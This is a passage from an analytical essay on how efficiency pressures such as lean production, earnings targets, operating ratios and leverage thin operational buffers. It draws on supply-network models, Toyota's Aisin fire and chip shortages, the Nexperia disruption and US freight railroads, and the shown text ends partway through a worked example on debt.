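delay of a task = max(worst delay among the tasks it waits for − *B*, 0) + new delay.

*B* is the schedule's time buffer. Suppose *B* is 30 minutes, and a flight needs an aircraft that arrives 20 minutes late and a crew that arrives 35 minutes late. The flight inherits 5 minutes of delay. If a problem at the gate adds another 10, the flight leaves 15 minutes late and passes that delay on. With a 40-minute buffer, it would have inherited no delay.

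Delays die out if the buffer is above a critical size and grow without limit if it is below that size. Near the critical size, a small delay may set off an avalanche of delays of almost any size. The buffer has to exceed the average new delay if each task waits for only one other, and it has to be larger if each task waits for the slowest of several. For a very large random network with exponentially distributed new delays averaging 10 minutes, the critical buffer is 10 minutes if each task waits for one other, about 27 if it waits for two, and about 40 if it waits for five. A scheduler who looked only at the average delay would set the buffer far too low when tasks wait for several others. An earlier review, *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024), gives the 2021 obstruction of the Suez Canal as an example of a delay that spread through just-in-time supply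 chains.

Inventories protect against shortages, much as time buffers protect against delays. *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (Martin, Moran and colleagues, 2026) models firms that each make one product from several inputs. No input can replace another, so the scarcest one limits a firm's output. The parameter *κ* (kappa) measures how much extra inventory firms try to hold. At *κ* = 0 they order only what they need for the next period, and at *κ* = 1 they aim for twice that amount. Each firm's productivity also fluctuates at random, independently of the others, and *σ* (sigma) measures the size of these shocks. A supplier that runs short divides what it has among its customers in proportion to their orders.

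In simulations with six suppliers per firm and *κ* at 2.6, the critical shock size is about 0.78. A large economy fluctuates around a steady level of output when shocks are smaller than this, but larger shocks eventually make it collapse, and practically all production stops for good. For a given shock size, collapse is almost certain if inventories are below a critical level. Total output becomes much more volatile near the boundary, even though each shock directly hits only one firm. Once the shock size *σ* passes roughly 1, no amount of inventory can prevent collapse.

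It is hard to notice when an economy is just on the wrong side of the boundary. In a version of the model with goods that perish very quickly, the time to collapse is roughly *σ*<sub>c</sub> / (*σ* − *σ*<sub>c</sub>) periods, where *σ*<sub>c</sub> is the critical shock size. The economy collapses in about ten periods if shocks are 10% above the critical size, and in about a hundred if they are 1% above it. Before it collapses, it builds up the kind of clean record that persuades planners to cut slack.

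Bouchaud connects these models to self-organized criticality, the idea that a system's own dynamics can carry it to the edge of instability and keep it there. *R*<sub>0</sub> is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. When *R*<sub>0</sub> is below 1, the total number of failures, including the first, is on average 1/(1 − *R*<sub>0</sub>), which is 2 at *R*<sub>0</sub> = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

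A system is unlikely to sit exactly at 1 by chance, unless something pushes it there. Sand falling slowly on a pile makes the slope steeper until avalanches start, and the avalanches then stop it getting any steeper. In Bouchaud's account, the search for efficiency pushes the system toward the critical point as the falling sand does. Crises are extremely rare while inventories are slightly above the critical level, so firms feel safe cutting inventories further. Eventually a major breakdown occurs, regulators step in, and the cycle starts again. Bouchaud bases his claim that optimization tends to consume redundancy mainly on this cycle, which he credits the economist Hyman Minsky with seeing long ago.

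The argument is strongest when the risk is also hard to estimate. In a related model of consumer confidence, the probability of a crisis depends exponentially on the model's parameters, and Bouchaud concludes that markets cannot price the risk efficiently. For example, if the chance of a crisis is *e*<sup>−10</sup>, a 20% error in the exponent changes it about sevenfold. A firm could include crises in its objective and still barely know how much to spend on preventing them.

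### Who chooses the inventories?

In the supply-network model, firms do not choose their inventories. The researchers set *κ* and hold it fixed while the simulation runs. Martin and colleagues state that they do not model the cost of inventories, and that they argue, but do not derive, that cost-cutting moves firms towards the boundary. The model therefore shows that thin inventories can be dangerous to everybody, but not that firms which count the danger would choose them. Martin and colleagues also cite a study of French firms, which found that those with low inventories or few alternative suppliers lost much more output in the COVID-19 disruptions. This is little evidence of why their inventories were low. Whether competition puts firms that hold more inventory at a disadvantage is a separate question.

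*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models firms that choose how much to invest in the reliability of their supply relationships. Each firm needs several essential inputs and has several potential suppliers for each. Each of a firm's supply relationships works with probability *x*, which the firm can pay to raise, for instance by finding more partners or by visiting suppliers to catch misunderstandings early. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier that can also produce.

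With two inputs and two potential suppliers for each, a firm whose suppliers can produce with probability *r* can itself produce with probability

(1 − (1 − *xr*)²)².

In a very long supply chain, firms and their suppliers are in the same position, so this must equal *r*. When *x* is 0.85, about 86% of firms can produce. When *x* is 0.84, the only solution is zero, so all production stops. The same small loss of reliability would have little effect if it hit only one firm, rather than every relationship at once.

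Elliott and colleagues prove that, in networks with at least three inputs per product, firms settle at the edge of this precipice under a range of conditions, even though each firm correctly weighs the cost of stronger relationships against its own risk of being unable to produce. A social planner who maximizes total output minus costs never settles there. Near the edge, slightly stronger relationships increase total output enormously at a modest cost, so the planner always invests more, or abandons the network if reliability is too expensive. A single firm invests less because it cannot shift the whole network and earns nothing from the benefit to its customers.

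I think this is the most telling result in the debate over interaction, and it counts against the inherent view. The planner optimizes just as thoroughly as the firms do, over a larger problem, and keeps a margin. The firms' objectives leave out the losses that their own unreliability causes to others. However, the result also weakens the hope that careful firms will protect the network by looking after themselves. The planner also has to know where the precipice is, which brings back the problem of estimation.

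In the supply-network model, the fragile region can disappear if firms can switch immediately to whichever supplier of an input is producing most. With ten inputs, this requires a little over three potential suppliers per input. Bouchaud takes this as a hint that fragility is "a design choice, not a fatality". The calculation assumes that shocks hit suppliers independently and that firms can switch in every period. Martin and colleagues accept that neither assumption is realistic. A supplier also needs spare capacity to take on new customers immediately, so diversification partly moves the slack to other firms.

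Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, which presents an older model, considers a forest in which a designer decides where to plant trees, knowing that fires will sometimes break out. Bare strips act as firebreaks but take up land that could grow timber. A designer who maximizes expected yield accounts for the average loss from every fire, yet fire sizes still follow a power law, so enormous fires are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

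In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer made the designer averse to very large losses. The average yield fell somewhat, and disastrously large fires became much rarer. So an objective can count rare failures and still permit catastrophes if it treats one huge loss as no worse than many small ones with the same total. The objective is again at fault, at least for fires that the designer knew to expect.

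Bouchaud claims less than his most quotable sentence suggests. He describes his models as plausible scenarios and says there is "no smoking gun", meaning no precise prediction that data have unambiguously confirmed. The closest to direct evidence is a calibration that puts *R*<sub>0</sub> at about 0.9 for price rises that prompt further price rises. That is close to critical, but the calibration does not cover inventories. He also recommends the remedy implied by the omission view, which is to include an explicit measure of robustness to small disturbances, uncertain parameters and tail events in any objective that operators, regulators or policymakers optimize. He accepts that this will raise costs in normal times.

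One of his own examples shows how much depends on what the optimizer knows. Customers like a busy restaurant, so the owner can raise the price to a certain point without losing any. Beyond that point attendance collapses, and a small price cut will not bring it back. If the owner knows exactly where that point is, the most profitable price is right at it.

Suppose instead that the owner's best guess is 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and that a collapse would wipe out all revenue. The price with the highest expected revenue is about 90, with a 2% risk of collapse, so optimization itself produces a margin of 10. But an owner who wrongly believes the standard deviation is 1 will charge about 97, and the true risk of collapse will be more than 25%.

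## Was lean production meant to strip out buffers?

Lean production can serve two objectives. Toyota developed it in the decades after the Second World War, largely under the engineer Taiichi Ohno, and manufacturers around the world have copied it. It is best known for keeping stock low. A manager can cut stock to find out why the factory needed it, or to free the money tied up in it. In a calm year, factories that cut stock for these different reasons may look much the same.

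### What Toyota wanted low stocks for

Ohno's central idea was "just-in-time", meaning that each part should reach the assembly line when it is needed and only in the amount needed. Athenarium's *Enduring lessons in business, production, and management from Taiichi Ohno* quotes a passage from his 1978 book in which he expected this to eliminate "waste, unevenness, and unreasonableness". Unreasonableness here means *muri*, or overburden, which is demanding more of a worker or machine than either can sustain, so working everybody as hard as possible counted as a fault in his system.

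Stock costs money to buy, store and handle, but Ohno's greater objection was that it hides problems. MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, write that conventional mass-production plants keep large buffers of parts, repair space, extra machines and spare workers. Because these buffers keep the line moving when something breaks, nobody has to find the cause.

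Suppose a drill that processes 100 parts an hour starts putting holes in the wrong place. If 1,000 parts lie between the drill and the next workstation, the workers there won't see a bad part for ten hours, and by then the drill will have made 1,000 of them. With only 20 parts in between, they will see one after 12 minutes. Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997) note in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* that Toyota encouraged its assembly workers to stop the line whenever a serious problem arose.

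Toyota also tried to remove the reasons for holding stock, such as uneven production. A plant that builds 500 vehicles a week, 100 of them vans, could build all the vans on Friday. The supplier of van doors would then need either a large stock or enough capacity to make a week's doors in a day. If the plant instead built 20 vans every day, the supplier could work steadily. Toyota calls this levelling, or *heijunka*. If levelling halved the standard deviation of demand in the newsvendor example, a buffer of 13 units would protect as well as 26 did before.

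Toyota (1973) described the system in a handbook that Ohno's team used for teaching. One stated aim of just-in-time is to make surplus capacity visible, since workers who are not allowed to produce ahead of demand will sometimes have nothing to do. Toyota suggests that they use this time to practise setting up machines faster.

### The buffer in the kanban formula

Toyota controls the stock between two workstations with cards, called *kanban*. Each full container carries one. When the later station starts on a container, its card goes back to the earlier station as an order for another, and the earlier station makes nothing without a card. The number of cards therefore caps the stock. The usual formula is

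cards = demand × lead time × (1 + safety factor) / container size,

where the lead time is how long it takes to replace a container. If the later station uses 100 parts an hour, the lead time is 2 hours, the safety factor is 10% and a container holds 20 parts, the formula gives

100 × 2 × 1.1 / 20 = 11 cards.

Ten cards would cover expected use, so the eleventh is a buffer of 20 parts. The planner has to choose it explicitly. Suppose use over two hours follows a bell curve with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. Eleven cards then cover demand 84% of the time, which makes sense if a missing part costs about five times as much as an idle one.

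Now suppose the company wants to halve its stock. If engineers cut the lead time to one hour, the formula gives 5.5, so the line needs 6 cards. The stock falls from 220 parts to 120, and the buffer above expected use is still 20. If a manager instead removes five cards without shortening the lead time, a report that shows only stock levels will look the same, but the 120 parts have to last two hours, so the line can use only 60 an hour.

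The first approach takes much more work. MacDuffie and Krafcik give the example of changing the die in a stamping press, which once commonly took several hours. Most Japanese plants had cut this to under ten minutes, often without major investment. Quick changes make small batches affordable.

Even a well-chosen safety factor covers only ordinary variation. If the supplier's factory burned down, the 20 spare parts would last only 12 minutes.

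### How lean came to mean less of everything

The term "lean production" comes from John Krafcik, an MIT researcher who had worked as an engineer at a joint Toyota and General Motors plant. Lean Blog's *Who Coined Lean Production?* (2013) recounts that his 1988 article contrasted "lean" plants with "buffered" ones. An endnote cites earlier work that used the words "fragile" and "robust".

The research that made lean production famous began on a small scale in 1986 and soon grew, according to MacDuffie and Pil (2012). *High Performance Manufacturing* (Krafcik and Roos, 1988) drew on visits to 54 assembly plants in 15 countries. Krafcik's article scored each plant's management on teamwork, visual control of the work, unscheduled absence and the floor space set aside for repairs. This index predicted productivity far better than automation or country did. MacDuffie and Krafcik later reported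 that lean plants needed fewer hours of work per car and produced fewer defects. Neither measure shows how a plant copes when a supplier fails for weeks, so this research did not test lean production against tail risk.

In its popular version, lean production simply meant eliminating inventory. An early book on just-in-time, published in 1983, was titled *Zero Inventories*, and Lean Blog's *L.A.M.E.: Thinking Lean = "Zero Inventories"* (2007) says that many people read no further than the title. The post's author had worked at a semiconductor company that thought it had become lean by drastically cutting its finished stock. Its production process had hundreds of steps and very unpredictable yields, so with so little stock it could not meet demand.

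*The Machine That Changed the World*, the 1990 book that made the term widely known, also encouraged this reading. Its chapter *The Industry of Industries in Transition* explains that lean production "uses less of everything", including half the human effort in the factory and far less than half the inventory. These figures described what good plants had achieved, but a manager or consultant could easily adopt them as targets. Cuts to stock and headcount show up quickly in the accounts, whereas training workers to find the causes of breakdowns takes years. Cutting stock also raises return on assets (profit as a share of what the firm owns).

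MacDuffie and Krafcik, early proponents of lean production, warned that without skilled and committed workers it would "quickly deteriorate and revert to mass production". They listed job security among the policies that support it, which is hard to reconcile with using "lean" to mean layoffs. The head of the Lean Enterprise Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the method, said a common hazard of the job was being invited to visit "a lean producer that isn't lean". Jonnalagadda (2026) makes a similar complaint in *When Lean Becomes Fragile*, arguing that many manufacturers have cut inventory and staff so far that they now suffer frequent stoppages.

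But consultants are not to blame for everything. Krafcik's own definition had lean plants keeping stock "at an absolute minimum". He accepted that this was riskier than the buffered approach, though he thought trained workers, responsive suppliers and good product design could neutralize many of the risks. Toyota's handbook gives cost reduction as the purpose, and adds that saving nine-tenths of one person's work does not reduce labour costs until the job needs one person fewer. Cutting headcount was therefore part of the original too, although an editor's note explains that Toyota had started out needing about nine times as many people per vehicle as Ford.

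MacDuffie and Krafcik replied that the fragility is useful, because people who know that one late delivery can stop the plant have a reason to stay in close touch with suppliers and fix problems early. They argued that, in practice, lean plants were no more prone to breakdown than others and often more resilient. This is plausible for late deliveries and worn drills, which are common enough for people to learn from them. It is less obvious that the same habits would help in a disaster.

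### The Aisin fire

Early on February 1, 1997, a fire destroyed the production lines at a factory in Kariya, Japan, where the parts maker Aisin Seiki made brake valves. Aisin was the only supplier of a valve that nearly every Toyota vehicle needed, and Nishiguchi and Beaudet report that the stock would last only two or three days. Practically all of Toyota's plants had closed by the following Tuesday.

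Toyota's plants began to reopen on Thursday, and within a few more days all of them were building cars at close to normal volume. More than 200 firms had helped, and about 70 of them made valves, most with no experience of making them. The first to deliver was a supplier with 320 employees. These firms used general-purpose machines in place of Aisin's specialized ones and shared solutions as they found them. Nishiguchi and Beaudet attribute the speed of the recovery to skills that just-in-time production had forced the firms to develop. Suppliers also had strong motives to help, since they were losing money while Toyota was closed and wanted its future business.

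This is good evidence that flexible people and machines can act as a buffer, but it doesn't show that the low stock was wise. Production continued at Isuzu, which had five days of valves and could switch to models that did not need them. Toyota lost about 70,000 vehicles of output. It made up most of them later with overtime, but Nishiguchi and Beaudet put its unavoidable losses at 20 to 30 billion yen.

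None of the firms that Nishiguchi and Beaudet interviewed, including Toyota, was considering giving up just-in-time. The two researchers argue that keeping a safety stock of each of the more than 30,000 parts in a vehicle would cost too much. A rough calculation suggests that this was right about most parts but wrong about the valve. Aisin made 32,500 valves a day, at no more than 1,400 yen each, so another five days of stock would have been worth at most about 230 million yen. Assuming that holding stock costs 10% of its value per year, the extra valves would have cost up to 23 million yen a year. They would have been worth it if they prevented a 20-billion-yen loss once in about 900 years. Extra stock would not have avoided the part of the loss that came from setting up emergency production, but the margin is wide enough to allow for that. If each vehicle contains a million yen of parts,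 five extra days of stock for every part would have cost almost 8 billion yen a year, and would have had to prevent such a loss every two or three years to be worth it.

In a report reproduced as CommerceNet's *Toyota Manages Quick Recovery from Fire*, Toyota's general manager of production control conceded that relying on one supplier with almost no stock was a calculated risk. Toyota also acknowledged that it had not accounted for the risk of fire. This fits the omission view well, because the calculation left out the event that stopped the plants.

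### Months of chips

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 did far more damage. Shirouzu writes in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, a March 2021 Reuters report, that Toyota expected trouble obtaining more than 1,200 parts and materials. Its production took about four months to return to normal in Japan and six months elsewhere. One of the main obstacles was the three-month shutdown of the chipmaker Renesas's largest plant, according to an account on Magzter.

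Toyota then drew up a list of 500 priority items, including chips, and required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips for the company, depending on how long an order took to arrive. It pays for this by returning part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers each year. It also built a database of its suppliers and their suppliers. Fortune (2021) reports that a Toyota executive credited this system with cutting the time needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours.

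A company spokesman called the stockpile "a classic lean solution", which fits the logic of the kanban formula, in which a longer lead time requires more stock. The stockpile also partly answers the objection that nobody can estimate the probability of an event nobody has thought of. Toyota based the size of the stock on how long replacement would take, so it did not need to predict what would cause the next shortage.

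In early 2021, a chip shortage during the pandemic forced Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis to slow or suspend some production. Toyota raised its planned output for the financial year ending that March and increased its profit forecast by 54%. It overtook General Motors in American sales for 2021, and Fortune (2022) reported that many carmakers, including General Motors, had begun to copy its supply-chain practices. The stockpile was only part of the reason, because Toyota had made its own chips for three decades and its engineers understood them unusually well. But Toyota had carried this slack for years and was the world's biggest carmaker in 2021, so competition left at least one very large firm some choice about keeping slack.

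Toyota's stockpile protected it only against shortages of the parts it held. In the summer of 2021, COVID-19 closed a factory in Vietnam that made wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a car's electrical parts. Outbreaks also closed chip-packaging plants in Malaysia. *How a single COVID case rocked the world's biggest carmaker* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) describes the disruption to Toyota. A reserve of chips could do little to help when the missing part was a harness.

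### The Nexperia disruption and since

Other carmakers promised to strengthen their supply chains after 2021. The next test came in late September 2025, when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by halting exports from the company's plant in Dongguan. Nexperia's chips are used in car parts from brakes to electric windows and sell for fractions of a penny each.

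Carmakers had rebuilt some of their buffers by then. Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025) noted that the industry had raised inventories since the pandemic. But European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage* reported that the European carmakers' association expected stocks of Nexperia chips to last "only a few weeks". Approving new suppliers and building up their production would take several months. Nissan and Honda cut production, and the German parts maker Bosch reduced working hours at its factories.

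A Reuters investigation in The Jerusalem Post found that one European carmaker did not normally prepare alternatives to these chips because they were so cheap and easy to get. But their low price is a good reason to stock more of them. Bosch was buying about 200 million euros' worth a year, so three months' supply would have tied up 50 million euros and cost about 5 million a year at the same assumed rate of 10%. Responding to the charge of not having learned from the past, a Nissan executive said that nobody could change all their supplies in three years. That is a fair defence of slow diversification, but a firm can usually add stock faster than it can approve a new supplier.

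Toyota's suppliers again had little disruption. Chiang and Hsiao report in *Toyota, suppliers weather Nexperia chip export halt with minimal disruption* that Toyota's main supplier, Denso, had ample stock and could replace 99% of the Nexperia chips it used with general-purpose chips from other companies. General Motors, which had long bought from several suppliers, also fared better than Honda. Some firms were lucky. S&P Global observed that distributors' stocks gave carmakers time to find alternatives, although nobody had intended those stocks as strategic reserves.

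A year later, most of the industry had not built large reserves. In July 2026, major chip suppliers said that carmakers and their suppliers were still buying mainly for immediate needs (Liu, *Auto chip demand recovers, but restocking remains elusive*, 2026). Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026), and its former Chinese business has set up a separate supply chain (DIGITIMES, *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days*, 2026).

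Restocking has since become harder. In November 2026, Nexperia's interim chief executive told Reuters that the company was "totally oversubscribed" because some competitors had moved capacity from basic chips to products for AI data centres. He said carmakers were already suffering "quite heavily" (Claims Journal, *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain*, 2026).

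## Do earnings targets and return on assets push managers to cut idle capacity?

Carmakers have a financial reason to rebuild their chip reserves slowly. Spare parts and idle machines lower a company's return on assets. Suppose a firm earns 10 on assets of 100, a return of 10%. If it sells 20 of spare machines and stock, pays the money to shareholders, and still earns 10, its return rises to 10/80, or 12.5%. The firm is now more vulnerable to a breakdown or a surge in orders, but the ratio doesn't measure that risk.

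Suppose the spare assets would have prevented a loss of 40 that occurs once in twenty years on average. Without them, the firm's expected profit is 8 a year, and its expected return on the remaining 80 is 10%, the same as before the sale. But its reported return will be 12.5% in 19 years out of 20 and −37.5% in the other year. A manager who stays for five years has a 77% chance of leaving before the loss occurs.

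Return on assets would be a poor guide even if it included this risk. Shareholders who can earn 8% elsewhere gain 1.6 a year from the 20 they receive in the sale, but lose 2 a year in expected damage. The sale therefore costs them 0.4 a year, while the expected return on assets stays at 10%. A firm that returns 10% can also raise the ratio by selling any asset that earns less than 10%, including one that earns 9% when capital costs only 8%.

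Economic value added, which is profit minus a charge for capital, avoids this second problem. At a charge of 8%, it falls from 2 to 1.6 when the firm sells its spare assets and counts the expected loss. But if the firm ignores the loss, economic value added rises to 3.6, so using this measure does not correct for a manager's failure to include the risk.

This arithmetic shows what a manager can gain by selling spare assets, but not how many managers act on it.

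### Cutting costs before the quarter ends

Return on assets penalizes slack that a company owns. An earnings target puts more pressure on slack that is a running expense, such as maintenance crews, training and standby staff, because cutting it raises profit almost at once. Large American companies report earnings every quarter, and investors compare them with the average of analysts' forecasts, called the consensus. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) recounts that eBay's shares fell 22% when its earnings for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent below the consensus.

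Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked financial executives what their companies would do to avoid missing an earnings target. They emailed a survey to 3,174 members of a professional organization and distributed paper copies at a conference in New York. About a tenth of the executives responded, representing 401 firms, and the main results come from 312 public companies. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives.

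Executives were asked what their company might do if it was at risk of missing its target near the end of a quarter. Among them, 79.9% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% agreed that it might delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 7.9% said it might alter its accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess a firm's accounting but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions.

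Another question was about a company that could take on a project with a 16% return when its capital cost 12%, but the project would reduce the quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. If the company would still exactly meet the consensus, the executives' average estimate of the probability that it would go ahead was 80%. The estimate fell to 59% if the project would cause a miss, and to 52% if the company was going to miss by 50 cents anyway. In that last case the company would miss the target with or without the project, so part of the reluctance must come from something else, perhaps a general dislike of making a bad quarter worse.

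The interviews suggest that small misses of earnings targets matter so much because investors assume a well-run company can always find another cent or two per share, so they see a miss as a sign that it has no reserves left. A maintenance budget that managers can trim in a bad quarter is therefore a buffer for reported earnings, but each cut leaves the machines with less of the upkeep they need to keep running.

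The survey is weaker evidence about spare capacity, because an executive who would cut only advertising counts towards the 79.9%. What people say they might do can also differ from what they do. Private companies have no share price to protect, yet a similar share of them, 86.4%, said they might cut discretionary spending. The survey included only 46 private companies, but their answers suggest that the stock market is not the only source of the pressure. About 70% of them said that meeting earnings benchmarks helps them avoid breaching their loan terms, compared with 27% of public companies.

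Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for the effects of such cuts in injury records in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*. They matched workplace data the US safety regulator collected from 2002 to 2011 with the earnings of 868 firms. They then compared firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with firms that missed or comfortably beat them, because a firm that barely meets a forecast is more likely to have strained to do so. According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at the firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. The difference is about 12%, and it was still 5 to 15% after controlling for other factors.

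The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Both remove slack, since precautions take time and tired employees need rest. The link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. This fits the omission view quite well, since managers seem to sacrifice less safety to meet a target when the firm bears more of the cost of an injury. However, some unmeasured difference between the two groups of firms could also explain the link. Injuries are also common enough to show up in ten years of data, but a firm could cut a reserve against a rare disaster without any visible effect in that time.

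Analyst attention may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially at firms with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts were present. The two findings are compatible, because outside scrutiny could discourage carelessness in general while managers still cut corners to hit a target just within reach.

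### Precision scheduled railroading

American freight railroads have spent years trying to lower their operating ratio, which is operating expenses divided by operating revenue. A lower ratio means a higher profit margin. *Freight Rail* (2022), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress, found that the average ratio for the seven largest railroads fell from 73% in 2011 to 62% in 2021, and that some were aiming for 60%. The seven railroads' net revenue rose by about 58% over the same period, to more than $28 billion.

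Six of the seven say they use precision scheduled railroading, which GAO credits to the railroad executive E. Hunter Harrison. The strategy has no fixed definition, but it generally means moving freight on more direct routes with fewer people, locomotives and railcars. One railroad described it in its annual report as relentlessly eliminating "every unproductive asset".

Suppose a railroad has revenue of 100 and expenses of 62, including 2 for standby crews and locomotives. Cutting them lowers its operating ratio from 62% to 60%. Dropping customers who bring in 10 and cost 8 to serve would also lower the ratio to 60%, with expenses of 54 and revenue of 90, but profit would fall from 38 to 36. A manager who pursues the ratio for its own sake may therefore turn away profitable business as well as cut slack. Four of the seven railroads told GAO that they had reduced how often they served some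 smaller customers, although they did so where fewer visits could still deliver all of a customer's cars.

| Seven largest US freight railroads | 2011 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 159,000 | 115,000 | −28% |
| Railcars | 358,000 | 243,500 | −32% |
| Locomotives | 24,730 | 23,600 | −5% |

These GAO figures overstate the loss of slack, because freight traffic, measured by weight and distance, also fell by about 11%. Relative to traffic, the railroads had about 19% fewer employees in 2021 but 7% more locomotives. Customers now own some of the missing railcars. Trains also became longer, which is a real gain in efficiency because long trains need fewer crew members per ton. The largest staff cuts, almost 40%, were among the people who maintain and repair equipment.

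The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the fall in rail employment before the pandemic to precision scheduled railroading. Regan (2023), a union leader, testified to Congress that railroads had stripped their networks of people and equipment to achieve the lowest possible operating ratios.

When the pandemic reduced demand in early 2020, some railroads furloughed workers. Demand surged within months, and by mid-2021 the railroads were struggling to hire. Coal ran low at power plants, and the operators of one plant told GAO that they had switched to natural gas partly because their coal had not arrived. Other customers moved freight onto trucks at a higher cost.

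In April 2022 the Surface Transportation Board, the federal regulator of rail service, held a hearing on the problem. An investment analyst told the Board that a railroad may run smoothly with few spare crews, but that bad weather or an unexpected loss of staff will then slow the whole network. In May, the Board's *Urgent Issues in Freight Rail Service* (2022) required all of the largest railroads to report more data, and ordered recovery plans from the four biggest, BNSF, CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific. The plans were so inadequate that the Board demanded corrections in June, in a statement calling the failure "particularly disturbing". They also showed more delays than the Board's usual data had captured. Because the rail network is tightly coupled, problems in one area can quickly spread elsewhere, as the Board warned in a later decision to keep monitoring all the large railroads.

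The railroads told GAO that their changes were meant to make service more efficient and reliable, and that safety had improved or stayed the same. They said they matched staff to demand before and early in the pandemic, then had trouble rehiring furloughed workers. One railroad acknowledged that derailments increased while employees adjusted to the new methods, but said its safety record had since become better than before.

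GAO did not settle the dispute. Federal safety officials found no clear causal link between adopting precision scheduled railroading and accident rates, although they had seen short-term increases at some locations. Officials at the Surface Transportation Board said the effect on service was unclear, and their more detailed service data began only in March 2017, after some railroads had already made the change. But they thought pursuing efficiency might have made it harder for railroads to recover from the pandemic, and most of the customers, workers and others GAO interviewed shared that concern.

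BNSF is the only large railroad that does not report using the strategy. It belongs to the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, so it has no share price of its own to defend. BNSF cut its staff by 9% between 2011 and 2021, while CSX and Norfolk Southern each cut theirs by 39%, as one would expect if pressure from the stock market drove the cuts. But even without the strategy, BNSF was one of the four railroads that had to file recovery plans. Canadian National and Kansas City Southern do use the strategy, and their American workforces stayed level or grew slightly.

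Thin staffing probably made the 2022 failures worse, but the evidence doesn't show how much the operating ratio was to blame. Railroads also had reasons to risk such failures whatever their target. Some customers can use only one railroad and have no affordable alternative by road or water. When their freight is late, they bear much of the loss and still have to use the same railroad.

### Would less frequent reporting help?

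Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, rejects the broader claim that American companies are too short-sighted. He argues that critics have made this charge for decades, so the damage should have appeared in profits by now, yet profits have remained high. This is a strong reply to the claim that companies neglect research or new products, since such neglect should eventually leave them with little to sell. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they keep too little spare capacity, because companies that save money by cutting it will report high profits as long as disasters are rare or mostly hurt other people, as the railroads did until the pandemic.

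Britain offers a more direct test of quarterly reporting, because it required listed companies to publish quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found that neither change had much effect on how much companies invested. Most companies kept publishing the updates when they no longer had to. But the British updates could be mostly text, so they may have put less pressure on managers than full quarterly accounts would. Investment is also an imperfect measure of slack, because a company can keep buying new machines while it lays off the people who would repair them.

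American companies have had to report quarterly since 1970. In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) to let them file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, alongside their annual report. Public comments closed on July 6 (XBRL US, 2026). *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reported that three organizations representing financial professionals had warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for investors. By October, the opposition was the largest that any federal rule proposal had ever provoked, according to *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (Zach, 2026). The rule was still a proposal in late November, when *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) reported that a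 group of Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

A longer reporting period would relieve some of the pressure, because good and bad quarters partly cancel out. If a company's quarterly earnings average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and quarters are independent, its half-yearly earnings average 200 with a standard deviation of about 14. A typical surprise then shrinks from 10% of earnings to 7%. A manager could also repair a machine in March without worrying about a report at the end of the month, but would still be tempted to delay repairs in June, when the half-year ends.

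Even this relief depends on companies not publishing earnings or forecasts between reports. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the proposal makes no general change to the rules on earnings announcements or forecasts, so a company could file half-yearly and still announce its profit every quarter. Many companies that switch will probably keep releasing important quarterly figures, at least at first, according to *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026), an analysis on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026) notes that loan terms could prevent others from switching. A manager who sells spare machines to lift the return on assets from 10% to 12.5% would have the same reason to do so under either schedule.

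## Do debt and private-equity ownership thin operating buffers?

A company that leaves the stock market no longer has to meet analysts' quarterly forecasts, but its new owners often buy it with borrowed money, which gives them a different reason to keep buffers thin. If the company fails, its lenders collect first, so a buffer that limits the damage may benefit only the lenders.

### Why indebted owners refuse a buffer worth buying

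Suppose a firm owes 100, due next year. There is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong and the firm will be worth 130. Otherwise a breakdown will leave it worth 60, or 100 if its owners spend 3 on a buffer now. The buffer has a 10% chance of saving 40, so it is worth 4 on average, 1 more than it costs.

| Expected value | Lenders | Owners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the buffer | 96 | 27 | 123 |
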